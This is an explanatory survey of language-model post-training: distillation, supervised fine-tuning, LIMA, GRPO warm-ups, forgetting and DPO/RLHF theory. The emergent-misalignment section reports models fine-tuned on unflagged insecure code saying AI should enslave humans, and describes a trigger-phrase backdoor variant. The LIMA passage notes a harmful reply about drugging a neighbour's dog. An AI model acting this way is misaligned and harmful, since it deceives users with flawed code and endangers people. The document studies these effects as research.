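A teacher's scores also reflect preferences unrelated to correctness, such as favouring short answers. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the danger with points on a plane. Each reply is a point that earns a reward of 1 if it lies on or above the horizontal axis. Every policy is a round, bell-shaped cloud of points with the same spread, so only its centre can change. The teacher's centre is at (−2, 2).

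For clouds like these, the KL divergence is half the squared distance between the centres, so training moves the student to the reachable centre nearest the teacher's. One student can move only along the vertical axis. It settles at (0, 2) and earns an average reward of 0.977. Another can move only along the diagonal where the two coordinates are equal. It settles at (0, 0), where half the cloud lies below the horizontal axis and the average reward is 0.5. Moving further up the diagonal could have raised its reward to almost 1, but would also have increased its distance from the teacher.

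In this example the KL divergence is the same in both directions, so SFT with unlimited demonstrations would produce the same two students. The example shows when it works to imitate a teacher that the student cannot match, but it gives no reason to prefer on-policy distillation over SFT.

Zhang and colleagues turn the idea into a general condition by splitting the teacher's signal into α times the reward and a remainder. If training stops within ε of the best possible signal, then

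shortfall in reward ≤ (ε + δ) / α,

where δ is the most that the remainder can favour any such student over the best one. A teacher's taste for short answers does no harm if all the good students need long ones.

To test the condition, they distilled two 7-billion-parameter teachers separately into DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which initially averaged 25.0% on AIME 2024 and 2025. Distillation from Skywork-OR1-Math-7B raised the student's score to 32.8%, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B raised it to only 27.1%, both averaged over three runs. The estimated bound on the shortfall was lower for the Skywork teacher, as the theory predicts.

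The teachers were the same size, so the number of parameters can't explain the difference. But with only two teachers and one student, the estimated bound had a good chance of ranking the teachers correctly by luck. Estimating the bound also required 162 saved versions of the student and the correct answers to the test problems, so a developer couldn't use it to choose a teacher before training.

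### Answers the model does not know

Human demonstrators know things that the model doesn't. Leo Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, argued that cloning such a person teaches a model to guess with confidence. If h is a fact known only to the demonstrator, the recorded replies follow

P(reply) = Σ P(reply | h) · P(h).

Sampling a reply from this distribution is equivalent to picking h at random, in proportion to how likely each possibility seems, and then replying as someone who had observed it would. The doctor's clone does this with blood tests. Gao also described the reverse case, in which a clone has more information than its demonstrator but still collects facts it doesn't need and then makes the demonstrator's mistakes.

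John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied a similar argument to chatbots in a 2023 talk, which The Decoder summarised. He compared a model's knowledge to a graph of facts learned in pretraining. If the graph links *Star Wars* to science fiction, fine-tuning on a question about the film's genre teaches the model to answer from the graph. But the training data might also include a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film when the correct answer, "Solo", isn't in the graph. The model then learns to answer such questions whether or not it has the relevant fact. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's output would also learn to invent more facts.

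A model can state a guess as fact even when its token probabilities are reasonable. It might give each of five towns a 20% chance of being someone's birthplace, which could be a fair estimate. But if every demonstration states its answer without hedging, the model will pick one town and state it without hedging too.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested a related claim on Google's PaLM 2-S. They asked the model each of a set of short factual questions 170 times, using different prompts and some random sampling, and sorted the questions by how often it answered correctly. They then fine-tuned it on questions of each kind. The table compares stopping at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, with training until the model had memorised everything.

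| Fine-tuning facts, by the model's original answers | All test questions: best point | All test questions: memorised | Best-known facts: best point | Best-known facts: memorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely answer always right | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Most likely answer sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Right only when sampled at random | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
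| Never right | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

Memorising unknown facts caused the model to give wrong answers to nearly half of the questions it had previously answered most reliably. But it learned unknown facts much more slowly than familiar ones, so a developer could avoid most of the harm by stopping training early. When training stopped at the best point, removing the unknown facts from mixed datasets made almost no difference to accuracy.

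Schulman was concerned with guesses about things the model doesn't know, whereas these accuracy figures mainly reflect errors about things it did know. The closest support for his argument is a 2024 experiment by Kang and others, which Gekhman and colleagues cite. When asked unfamiliar questions, the fine-tuned models imitated the replies that their training data had paired with unfamiliar examples.

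A newer experiment suggests the damage can come sooner. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented people with four attributes each, such as a university and a year of birth. They taught a model some of these facts through extra pretraining to control exactly what it knew. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-1.5B and ran key tests on three other models with up to 32 billion parameters.

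Replacing all the known facts about one attribute with unknown ones cut the model's accuracy on that attribute by more than half in three passes of fine-tuning, even though the test used facts it had learned in pretraining. Accuracy on real-world questions also fell. The overall share of unknown facts mattered less than whether the fine-tuning data still included any known facts about an attribute. When some remained, accuracy fell slowly at first as the researchers added unknown facts, but even a small number of unknown facts was very harmful when none did.

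Dang, Hu and colleagues found that the affected models gave less weight to the person's name when producing an answer. Adding a few known facts near the end of training restored this weight and much of the accuracy. The reduced weight is therefore a plausible cause of the lost accuracy, though the extra facts could have helped in other ways too.

Removing facts the model hasn't learned from the data doesn't train it to output "I don't know", because every remaining demonstration still contains an answer. On-policy distillation from a teacher that has learned those facts may not help either, since the teacher would assign little probability to "I don't know".

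Gekhman and colleagues tried to fix this directly by taking a dataset with equal numbers of known and unknown facts and replacing the answers to the unknown ones with "I don't know". At the best stopping point, the model answered 59% of test questions and got 62% of those right, compared with 43% when it answered everything. Wrong answers fell from 57% of all questions to 22%, but correct answers also fell, from 43% to 36%. The new labels also depended on what this model knew, so they would be wrong for a model that had learned different facts.

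## What supervised fine-tuning changes in a language model

OpenAI used about 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computing to pretrain GPT-3 and 4.9 to fine-tune it on demonstrations. (One petaflop/s-day is a million billion calculations a second for a day.) Fine-tuning used little more than a thousandth as much computing as pretraining, but it changed the model's answers a great deal. It is harder to tell whether the model gained new abilities or learned to use its old ones more helpfully.

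### InstructGPT before reinforcement learning

Ouyang and colleagues tested the supervised model separately from the finished InstructGPT. They trained it for 16 passes through the demonstrations. Its loss on held-out demonstrations stopped improving after the first pass, which is the usual sign of overfitting, but people's ratings of its answers and its scores from the reward model kept rising. The researchers used the reward model scores to choose which version to keep, so human preferences influenced even this model.

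Labellers ranked the supervised model below the finished InstructGPT but above GPT-3, even when GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions. They also ranked it above two versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN and T0, which are collections of standard language tasks with instructions attached. The FLAN version won only 30% of comparisons with the supervised model and the T0 version 27%, although each had trained on about a million examples and the supervised model on only 13,000 demonstrations. Those demonstrations resembled the requests of OpenAI's customers, while most of the FLAN and T0 examples did not. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of customers' requests, and classification and question answering about 18%.

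The results on standard tests were mixed. The table compares the largest GPT-3 with the supervised model of the same size, first with only the question in the prompt and then with solved examples added.

| Test | GPT-3, question only | Supervised, question only | GPT-3, with examples | Supervised, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP: reading and arithmetic | 27.5 | 15.8 | 35.3 | 35.9 |
| SQuADv2: reading | 64.3 | 57.7 | 69.8 | 65.9 |
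| QuAC: reading in dialogue | 42.6 | 45.2 | 45.4 | 48.8 |
| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 39.9 | 35.1 |
| HellaSwag: common sense | 78.1 | 75.3 | 79.1 | 74.1 |

The supervised model lost 12 points on DROP when the prompt contained no examples, but lost nothing when it did. It could evidently still do the task, but without examples it probably no longer gave the short answers that score well on the test. On translation, the loss was larger with examples than without, so a change of format can't explain every loss.

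The supervised model's answers also became more truthful, but mostly because more of them were uninformative. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the share of true answers rose from 28% to 52%, while the share of answers both true and informative rose only from 25% to 27%. When the prompt included sample answers and an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless certain, true answers rose from 44% to 85%, but true and informative ones fell from 24% to 21%.

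After supervised fine-tuning, GPT-3 invented facts less often in tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only what is in the prompt. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, which announced InstructGPT, gives rates of 41% for GPT-3, 8% for the supervised model and 17% for the finished InstructGPT, although the InstructGPT paper gives 21% for the finished model. This is compatible with the finding, also reported by Lin, Gao and colleagues, that training on unfamiliar facts can make a model more likely to invent others, because the prompts in these tasks contained the facts the model needed.

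### A thousand demonstrations

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested how few demonstrations a strong base model needs. They fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on exactly 1,000 examples, with no preference training. They took 750 from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves in a uniform style, and took 50 from an existing collection of language tasks, editing some of these to match that style.

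People compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other chatbots. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, Bard's 58% of the time, and DaVinci003's 65% of the time. OpenAI trained DaVinci003 with reinforcement learning from human feedback, but also started from a different base model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. A fairer comparison was between LIMA and the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 machine-generated examples, and people tended to prefer LIMA's answers.

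In separate tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, filtering the examples for quality and style raised the average score by half a point on a six-point scale, and varied prompts also helped. Using up to 16 times as many examples from the same source didn't help. ChatGPT graded the responses, so these results are less certain than the human comparisons.

A few examples can change a whole type of behaviour. LIMA's training data contained no conversations, and in test chats it failed on 15 of 42 turns. Zhou and colleagues trained a new version with 30 conversations added, and it failed on 1 of 46. The share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%.

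Refusals are a harder case. InstructGPT's researchers put helpfulness first in training and left refusals to later work, whereas LIMA's training data included 13 replies that partly or fully declined a harmful request and explained why. LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, including only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. When a user asked what to slip into a neighbour's dog's food to keep it quiet, for example, LIMA recommended an antihistamine and explained how to give it. Zhou and colleagues don't compare LIMA with a model trained without the 13 refusals, so we can't tell how much they contributed.

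Zhou and colleagues built their dataset to test the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, the idea that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. They interpreted their results as strong support for this hypothesis. LIMA shows that a strong model can become a useful assistant without much new knowledge, but it does not show that fine-tuning cannot add any. Gekhman and colleagues' model did eventually memorise new facts, but it became less accurate on facts it already knew.

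*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) similarly objects that such studies show only that superficial methods work to some degree. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) adds that supporters have used three kinds of evidence: training on few examples, changing few parameters, and prompting alone. Because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely, critics and supporters could interpret the evidence differently.

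### A warm-up for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs attempts that differ in quality. In GRPO, a common method for language models, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and a program scores them. Each answer's weight in training is

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

As Han and colleagues noted, a group in which every answer fails gives no training signal. If each answer succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of eight contains both successes and failures is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. That is about 0.8% when p is 0.1%, 34% when p is 5%, and 83% when p is 20%. By raising p, a short round of supervised fine-tuning can make reinforcement learning far more efficient, even if the model still fails most of the time.

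*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes what happened when reinforcement learning was tried without supervised fine-tuning first. In Verma's first run, the reward stayed at zero for 156 steps because the model never completed the task. A search agent also got stuck because all its queries were malformed and failed the same check. After supervised training on a few hundred well-formed examples, some attempts passed and reinforcement learning could begin.

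The lesson about the order of stages is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Verma attributes the 156 wasted steps to the missing supervised stage in one chapter, but in another to a task that was too hard, and reports that an easier task fixed the problem. Verma doesn't report a controlled comparison of the two remedies. In a different run, on number puzzles, every answer failed because a 256-token limit cut it off, and fine-tuning on longer answers would not have fixed that.

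The supervised stage usually runs smoothly. In one of Verma's runs, the loss fell from 1.286 to 0.307 in 313 steps, and the share of recorded tokens the model predicted correctly rose from 75% to 93%. Both figures measure how well the model predicts each token when given the correct earlier ones, so Verma recommends checking answers that the model writes unaided.

Large developers often use supervised fine-tuning more than once. According to Verma's summary, DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 on a small set of worked solutions, then with reinforcement learning, then on the resulting model's best outputs, and then with reinforcement learning again. Training for Alibaba's Qwen3 also began with long worked solutions, followed by reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a stage combining different skills, and more general reinforcement learning.

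A supervised warm-up isn't always necessary before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, and it became good at competition mathematics. But its reasoning was often hard to read and mixed languages, which was one reason DeepSeek added a supervised stage to R1.

The best supervised model may not be the best starting point for reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues started from a model trained for two passes, with 10% pretraining data mixed in, instead of the one trained for 16 passes, but they found that this choice had little effect on the final result.

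### Changes inside the model

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) looked for changes in a model's *activations*, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. Chopra fine-tuned separate copies of Google's Gemma 3 1B on logical inference, school maths, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. The first three tasks had 2,000 training examples each, and the last had 50.

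The study compared the activations before and after training using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. It then repeated the comparison with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that describes activations using a few features from a large dictionary. A feature often has a meaning people can recognise, such as computer code or polite greetings. The table shows the similarities at the end of training for an early layer and a late one.

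| Training task | Activations, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Features, layer 7 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| School maths | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusals | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Tool calls | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

The activations barely changed direction, while the features changed much more, especially in the late layer. Part of this difference may come from the tool, which counts a feature as inactive until it passes a threshold, so a small shift in the activations can turn a feature on or off. Chopra didn't test whether the altered features affected the model's answers.

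Chopra also concludes that refusal training is unusual in mainly affecting early layers, because 30 features switched on or off in layer 7 and only 10 in layer 22. However, the method keeps ten features for each unusual direction of change, so these counts represent three directions in layer 7 and one in layer 22. By the similarity measure in the table, refusal training changed the late layer more than the early one, as the other tasks did.

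Some altered features seemed unrelated to the task. After training on logical inference, four of the ten features that switched in layer 22 were for computer code, though this is a small sample. All the results come from one small model that had already learned to follow instructions, so they can't show what happens when a base model first becomes an assistant.

### Can a copy beat its demonstrator?

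The case for a ceiling is that a perfect copy makes the same choices as the demonstrator with the same probabilities, so it earns the same average reward. If it copies several demonstrators, it earns a weighted average of their rewards, which can't exceed the reward of the best one.

But developers can make the model's likely choices even likelier by sampling at a *temperature* τ below 1. This means raising each copied probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Suppose three chess players face a position with one good move. Each plays it 40% of the time and otherwise makes one particular mistake, which is different for each player. A perfect copy of the group plays the good move 40% of the time and each mistake 20% of the time. The good move's share rises to 57% at a temperature of 0.5 and 91% at 0.2, and approaches 100% near zero.

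Edwin Zhang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this effect in *Transcendence* by training small language models on records of online chess games, limiting each model to players below a certain rating. At temperatures near zero, models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at about 1,500. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 didn't clearly beat its demonstrators. The researchers attribute this to the stronger players' choices varying less, which left fewer individual mistakes to cancel out.

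So the ceiling applies to an exact copy sampled at its original temperature, but not to every policy derived from it. Lowering the temperature can beat the ceiling only in limited cases, though. If all three players in the example shared the same favourite mistake, the copy would give that move a probability of 60%, and at a low temperature it would play the mistake nearly every time. Choices are also easier to combine in chess than in an essay, where good writers may have no most common next sentence.

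### Memorising and generalising

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) argued in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* that supervised fine-tuning teaches answers that fit only the training conditions. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks and then tested it under different rules. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a street-navigation task, the model learned to give directions such as "north" and then had to use "left" and "right". Each task had a text-only version and a version with images.

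| Accuracy under the changed rules | Before further training | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The difference is large, but reinforcement learning didn't produce it alone. Chu and colleagues first gave the model some supervised training, because without it the model didn't follow instructions well enough for reinforcement learning to work. Both methods start from the resulting model, shown in the "before" column, so the experiment compares more supervised training with a switch to reinforcement learning.

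The navigation scores may also have a narrower explanation. Every training prompt used compass directions, so the model could fit the training data without using the part of the instructions that specifies which direction words to use. If it kept answering "north" when the test required "left", it would score close to zero even if it could work out the route.

Xiaofeng Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of explanation in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, using the card game and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. When they varied the instructions during training, supervised models handled new rules well. Adding worked reasoning to the demonstrations helped with harder problems, and the two changes together matched or beat reinforcement learning. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that performance under changed conditions rose early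 in supervised training and fell later. Reinforcement learning then recovered most of that loss.

The original measurements still hold after these replies, but the general claim is weaker. Supervised training does produce rigid models when it continues for too long on one fixed set of instructions. A developer can avoid much of this rigidity by varying the data and stopping earlier. Reinforcement learning seems to require less of this care over data and stopping time.

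### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much models forget when they learn a new task from demonstrations and when they learn it through reinforcement learning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, and also trained a robot policy. At the same score on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning had lost less of their earlier ability. The researchers propose that forgetting depends on the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model, measured on prompts from the new task.

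A short calculation shows why the methods differ in this respect. Let μ be the starting model, p its success rate and F, as before, the distribution of its correct replies. For any policy q that is always right,

KL(q ‖ μ) = KL(q ‖ F) + log(1/p).

The second term is the same for every perfect policy, so the one closest to μ is F, which keeps the model's correct replies in their original proportions. Reinforcement learning tends towards a solution near μ because it reinforces replies that the model already writes. A demonstrator may give correct replies in different proportions, which adds the first term.

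For example, suppose the model solves a problem by one valid method 30% of the time, by another 10% of the time, and fails otherwise. Keeping only its correct replies gives a policy that uses the first method 75% of the time and the second 25%, at a distance of log(1/0.4), or 0.92, from the original model. A perfect copy of a demonstrator who always uses the second method is at a distance of log(1/0.1), or 2.30. Both policies are always right, but the copy is much further from the original model.

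The KL divergence explained about 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-labelling experiment with several acceptable labels per image, and about 71% in language models. Shenfeld and colleagues then built an artificial set of demonstrations for the small experiment from the correct labels closest to the starting model. Supervised training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The forgetting therefore comes from the choice of demonstrations rather than the supervised loss. This is consistent with the small amount of forgetting that Zhang, Gai and colleagues found with a reachable expert.

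A model's distance from its starting point is unlikely to fully explain what it loses in fine-tuning. When Ouyang and colleagues trained a small InstructGPT model with reinforcement learning, its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 fell. Raising the penalty on KL divergence to 100 times its usual strength didn't fully restore them, but mixing in pretraining data did. A model can stay close to its starting point on the new prompts and still change on prompts it is no longer trained on.

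### Broad effects of narrow fine-tuning

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found a more troubling kind of generalisation in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with security flaws it didn't mention. None of the examples discussed ethics, politics or AI. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

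On eight selected questions, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, such as those saying that AI should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. On a broader set of questions the researchers had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%. The effect was weaker in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an openly available model, with a rate of about 5% on the selected questions.

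Several controls help to explain the result:

- Training on secure code produced no misaligned answers to the selected questions, so training on code was not enough.
- Training on the same insecure code produced almost none when the user had asked for it for a computer-security class.
- Training the model to comply with harmful requests produced few misaligned answers to ordinary questions. That model accepted about 65% of harmful requests in one test, whereas the insecure-code model accepted only about 4%.
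- When the training data contained insecure code only after a particular trigger phrase, the model gave misaligned answers about half the time with the phrase and almost never without it.

The class example matters most because the code was the same and only the apparent reason for writing it had changed. In Gao's account of cloning, a model acts as if it had inferred a hidden fact about its demonstrator. On one interpretation, the hidden fact here is that the demonstrator is an assistant that secretly gives people flawed code. Such an assistant might also give harmful answers on other subjects, so making one behaviour more likely would make the others more likely too.

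Miles Wang and colleagues (2025) found support for this interpretation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They used a sparse autoencoder to identify features linked to "misaligned personas" in the model's activations. Strengthening the most important feature made an ordinary model give misaligned answers, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Changing the feature directly gives stronger evidence that it affects the model's answers than comparing features before and after training.

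They also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding a reasoning model for bad answers, so it isn't specific to imitation. Supervised fine-tuning on a few hundred examples of good behaviour was enough to bring a misaligned model's answers back to normal.

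## What a preference stage adds to an imitated policy

A policy that imitates its demonstrators exactly repeats their mistakes as often as they make them. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A language model should be able to describe the misconception, but it should not state it as fact in half of its answers on the subject. A preference stage uses people's judgements of which responses are better to change how often the model gives each kind of answer.

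### The objective and its solution

In the usual version of this stage, developers look for the policy π that maximises

(average reward of π's responses) − β · KL(π ‖ μ)

on each prompt. Here μ is the reference policy, normally the SFT model, and β sets the price of moving away from it. Rafailov and colleagues explain that without this price, the policy could collapse onto a single high-reward response. It could also drift towards responses so unlike the reward model's training data that the scores become unreliable.

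The best policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference by exp(r/β) and rescales:

π*(y) = μ(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of μ(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses. To see why, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives r(y) = β log[π*(y)/μ(y)] + β log Z. Putting this into the objective cancels μ and leaves

β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

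The model in the earlier example writes responses A, B and C 10%, 60% and 30% of the time, and their rewards are 2, 1 and 0. If β is 1, then before rescaling, the formula multiplies A's share by e² (about 7.4) and B's by e (about 2.7), and leaves C's unchanged.

| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.80 | 0 |
| Perfect clone of the winners | 15% | 66% | 19% | 0.96 | 0.03 |
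| Best policy for β = 1 | 28% | 61% | 11% | 1.16 | 0.18 |
| Best policy for β = 0.5 | 54% | 43% | 3% | 1.51 | 0.69 |
| Always A | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2.00 | 2.30 |

Cloning the winners changes the model about as much as a preference stage with β = 2, which would give 17%, 63% and 19%. Developers who want a larger change can lower β and keep the same comparisons.

For β = 1, subtracting the penalty β log[π*(y)/μ(y)] from each response's reward leaves all three responses with the same net reward, 0.98. A's higher penalty exactly offsets its higher reward, so moving probability from one response to another gains nothing.

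Real text has far too many possible responses to compute Z, so developers have the model write some responses, calculate each one's net reward, and raise the probability of those that score above average. They then repeat this with fresh responses from the updated model, which the reward model can score without more human judgements. As A becomes more probable, it appears in more of the samples.

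### From the solution to DPO

DPO reaches the same formula without a separate reward model and without sampling during training. In the Bradley–Terry model, only the difference between two rewards matters. When we subtract the loser's reward from the winner's, Z cancels because it is the same for both:

r(winner) − r(loser) = β log[π*(winner)/μ(winner)] − β log[π*(loser)/μ(loser)].

Rafailov and colleagues put this difference into the Bradley–Terry formula and replace π* with the model in training. The loss for one comparison is then

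− log σ( β log[π(winner)/μ(winner)] − β log[π(loser)/μ(loser)] ).

The quantity β log[π(y)/μ(y)] is called the *implicit reward*. It measures how far training has raised or lowered a response's probability. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this form can represent every reward function up to a constant for each prompt. These constants affect neither the comparisons nor the best policy.

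Each update raises the winner's log-probability and lowers the loser's. Its size is β times the chance the model currently gives the loser of winning. Suppose the judge compares responses A and B many times and picks A 73% of the time. The model's implicit rewards all start at zero, so it initially gives each response a 50% chance of winning, and A's more frequent wins raise A's probability. The updates balance once the model gives A a 73% chance of winning, because A's wins then have a weight of 0.27 and B's wins a weight of 0.73.

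The losers offset most of B's initial advantage, because B makes up 54% of them as well as 66% of the winners. The weighting also matters, since Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without it could make the model's output degenerate.

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, so training can widen the gap while lowering the probability of both. Xiao and colleagues saw this when they trained Mistral-7B, as even the chosen responses became steadily less likely. After DPO, Mistral-7B's accuracy on the school maths problems of GSM8K fell from 28.1% to 21.8%, and Llama 3 8B's fell from 46.3% to 38.7%. They attribute these drops to the falling probabilities, which is plausible because few other responses can replace a correct worked solution, but they did not vary the probabilities separately from the rest of the method.

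### Three jobs for the supervised model

In the standard recipe, the SFT model is the starting point for training, the source of the outputs that people compare, and the anchor μ in the penalty. The reward model often starts from the same weights, with an added layer that produces a single score.

Developers can use different models for these jobs, and each choice has a different effect. The starting point doesn't appear in the solution, so it matters only because real training stops before reaching the optimum. The source, the model that writes the pairs, limits what developers can learn from the comparisons. If it never gives a short answer, the comparisons can't show whether the judges would have liked one.

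The solution includes the anchor, so changing the anchor changes the best policy. Rafailov and colleagues' dialogue experiment, for instance, used a clone of the winners as the anchor, so the judges' preferences counted twice, once through the anchor and once through the comparisons. In the A, B, C example with β = 1, using this kind of anchor would change the best policy from 28%, 61% and 11% to 36%, 58% and 6%.

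### Coverage

The solution multiplies the reference's probabilities, so the best policy never writes a response that the reference never writes, whatever its reward. Suppose a fourth response, D, has a reward of 10. If the reference writes D once in a billion responses, the best policy for β = 1 writes it about eight times in a million.

Sampling is a stricter limit, because reinforcement learning can only reward a response that the model has written. A million samples from this reference policy would have a 0.1% chance of including D. Language models give every token at least a tiny probability, so a true zero is rare, but a response this unlikely is effectively impossible to sample.

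A preference stage can only redistribute probability among responses the model already produces now and then. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this limit. Log loss raises the probability of a recorded response however unlikely it was, so a demonstration would teach the model to write a response it almost never produces. A preference stage can still surpass the demonstrations, because a model that has learned from 13,000 of them can write many good responses that aren't among them.

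DPO can break the rule, though not in a useful way. In their 2026 tutorial, Zeng and colleagues repeat an example from an earlier study, in which the reference policy gives two responses a probability of one half each and a third response a probability of zero. In the only comparison, the first response is preferred to the second. DPO's loss is at its minimum whenever the policy gives the second response zero probability and the first some. A policy that gives the third response 90% of the time can therefore have the same loss as one that always gives the first. The KL penalty in the original objective would rule that policy out, because its divergence from the reference is infinite.

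So DPO can make a response more likely even though nobody wrote or judged it. Zeng and colleagues conclude that DPO is a poor choice when the comparisons cover few of the possible responses. In their test on Anthropic's dialogue data, GPT-4 rated the PPO model's answer better in 42% of cases and the DPO model's in 30%, with ties in the rest.

### Whether the preference stage is imitation

Maximising the penalised reward is, as derived earlier, the same as minimising KL(π ‖ π*). This resembles imitation with π* as the demonstrator, and the KL divergence takes its arguments in the same order as in on-policy distillation. However, no recordings of π* exist, and developers know it only through the reward and the reference policy.

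Xiao and colleagues make the stronger claim that RLHF imitates the distribution of chosen responses. In their account, reward modelling clones the chosen responses with a policy of the form μ · exp(r), and reinforcement learning then distils that policy into the final model. The cloning step relies on the approximation described earlier, which uses the recorded pair in place of the whole reference policy.

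That approximation makes a large difference in the example. For μ · exp(r) to match the winners exactly, the rewards of A, B and C would have to be 0.41, 0.09 and −0.44, up to a constant, which gives a gap of 0.85 between A and C. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the same comparisons recovers the true gap of 2. A reward model therefore corrects for the fact that a winner only had to beat one other draft, rather than describing the winners' distribution.

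From this account Xiao and colleagues built a method called direct imitation learning (DIL), which aims to minimise KL(π ‖ chosen responses). Writing ρ(y) for π(y)/μ(y), the default loss on each pair is

− ρ(winner) + ½ · ρ(loser)².

In the underlying theory, the second term should average over responses from the reference policy, and the method would then reproduce the winners' 15%, 66% and 19%. Xiao and colleagues use the rejected responses instead, to make those less likely. Despite its name, DIL gets a good deal of its effect from this substitution, which moves the lowest loss in the example to 27%, 62% and 11%, almost exactly what RLHF gives with β = 1.

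In the paper's tests, DIL raised accuracy on GSM8K to 32.2% for Mistral-7B and 49.0% for Llama 3 8B, while DPO lowered it. On real human comparisons with a smaller model, GPT-4 preferred DIL's summaries to the dataset's chosen ones 60% of the time, against 58% for DPO, and its dialogue responses 65% of the time, against 59%. These are good results for the loss, but they don't show that imitating preferred responses is enough.

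In *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, Wang and colleagues connect the stages from the other side, arguing that supervised fine-tuning already learns a reward of the same kind as DPO's. For whole responses, the connection follows from the formulas above. For any reward r,

(average r of the demonstrations) − max over π of [ (average r of π) − β · KL(π ‖ μ) ]

= β · (average of log[π*(y)/μ(y)] over the demonstrations).

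The left side is the difference between the demonstrations' reward and the best penalised reward any policy could earn. Because μ on the right side is fixed, this difference is largest for the reward whose best policy gives the demonstrations the highest likelihood. Supervised fine-tuning also maximises this likelihood, so we can describe it as a search for a reward under which the demonstrations score well.

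Wang and colleagues derive a version for individual tokens from a large family of divergences, and obtain ordinary fine-tuning by choosing total variation. Their proof treats a function linked to total variation as the identity, which is true only for rewards within a fixed range, but log-ratios can be arbitrarily large. The whole-response identity doesn't need that step, so the general idea still holds.

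Supervised fine-tuning and DPO define an implicit reward in the same way, but only DPO recovers the reward that produced the comparisons. In the example, fine-tuning on the winners gives A, B and C implicit rewards of 0.41, 0.09 and −0.44. Training with DPO at β = 1 gives 1.02, 0.02 and −0.98, which are the judge's true rewards shifted by a constant.

The theory did suggest some practical changes to the supervised stage. Besides the lower learning rate described earlier, Wang and colleagues tried losses based on two other divergences, Pearson χ² and squared Hellinger, which still restrain the model from drifting away from the base model. After a later round of DPO, these losses raised win rates on instruction-following tests by up to four percentage points.

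### Why sampling helps when the optimum is the same

DPO and RLHF have the same solution in theory, yet training with fresh samples usually works better. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is puzzling. A reward model learns only from the recorded comparisons, so it can't contain more information about people's preferences than those comparisons do, and sampling from the policy adds no human judgements.

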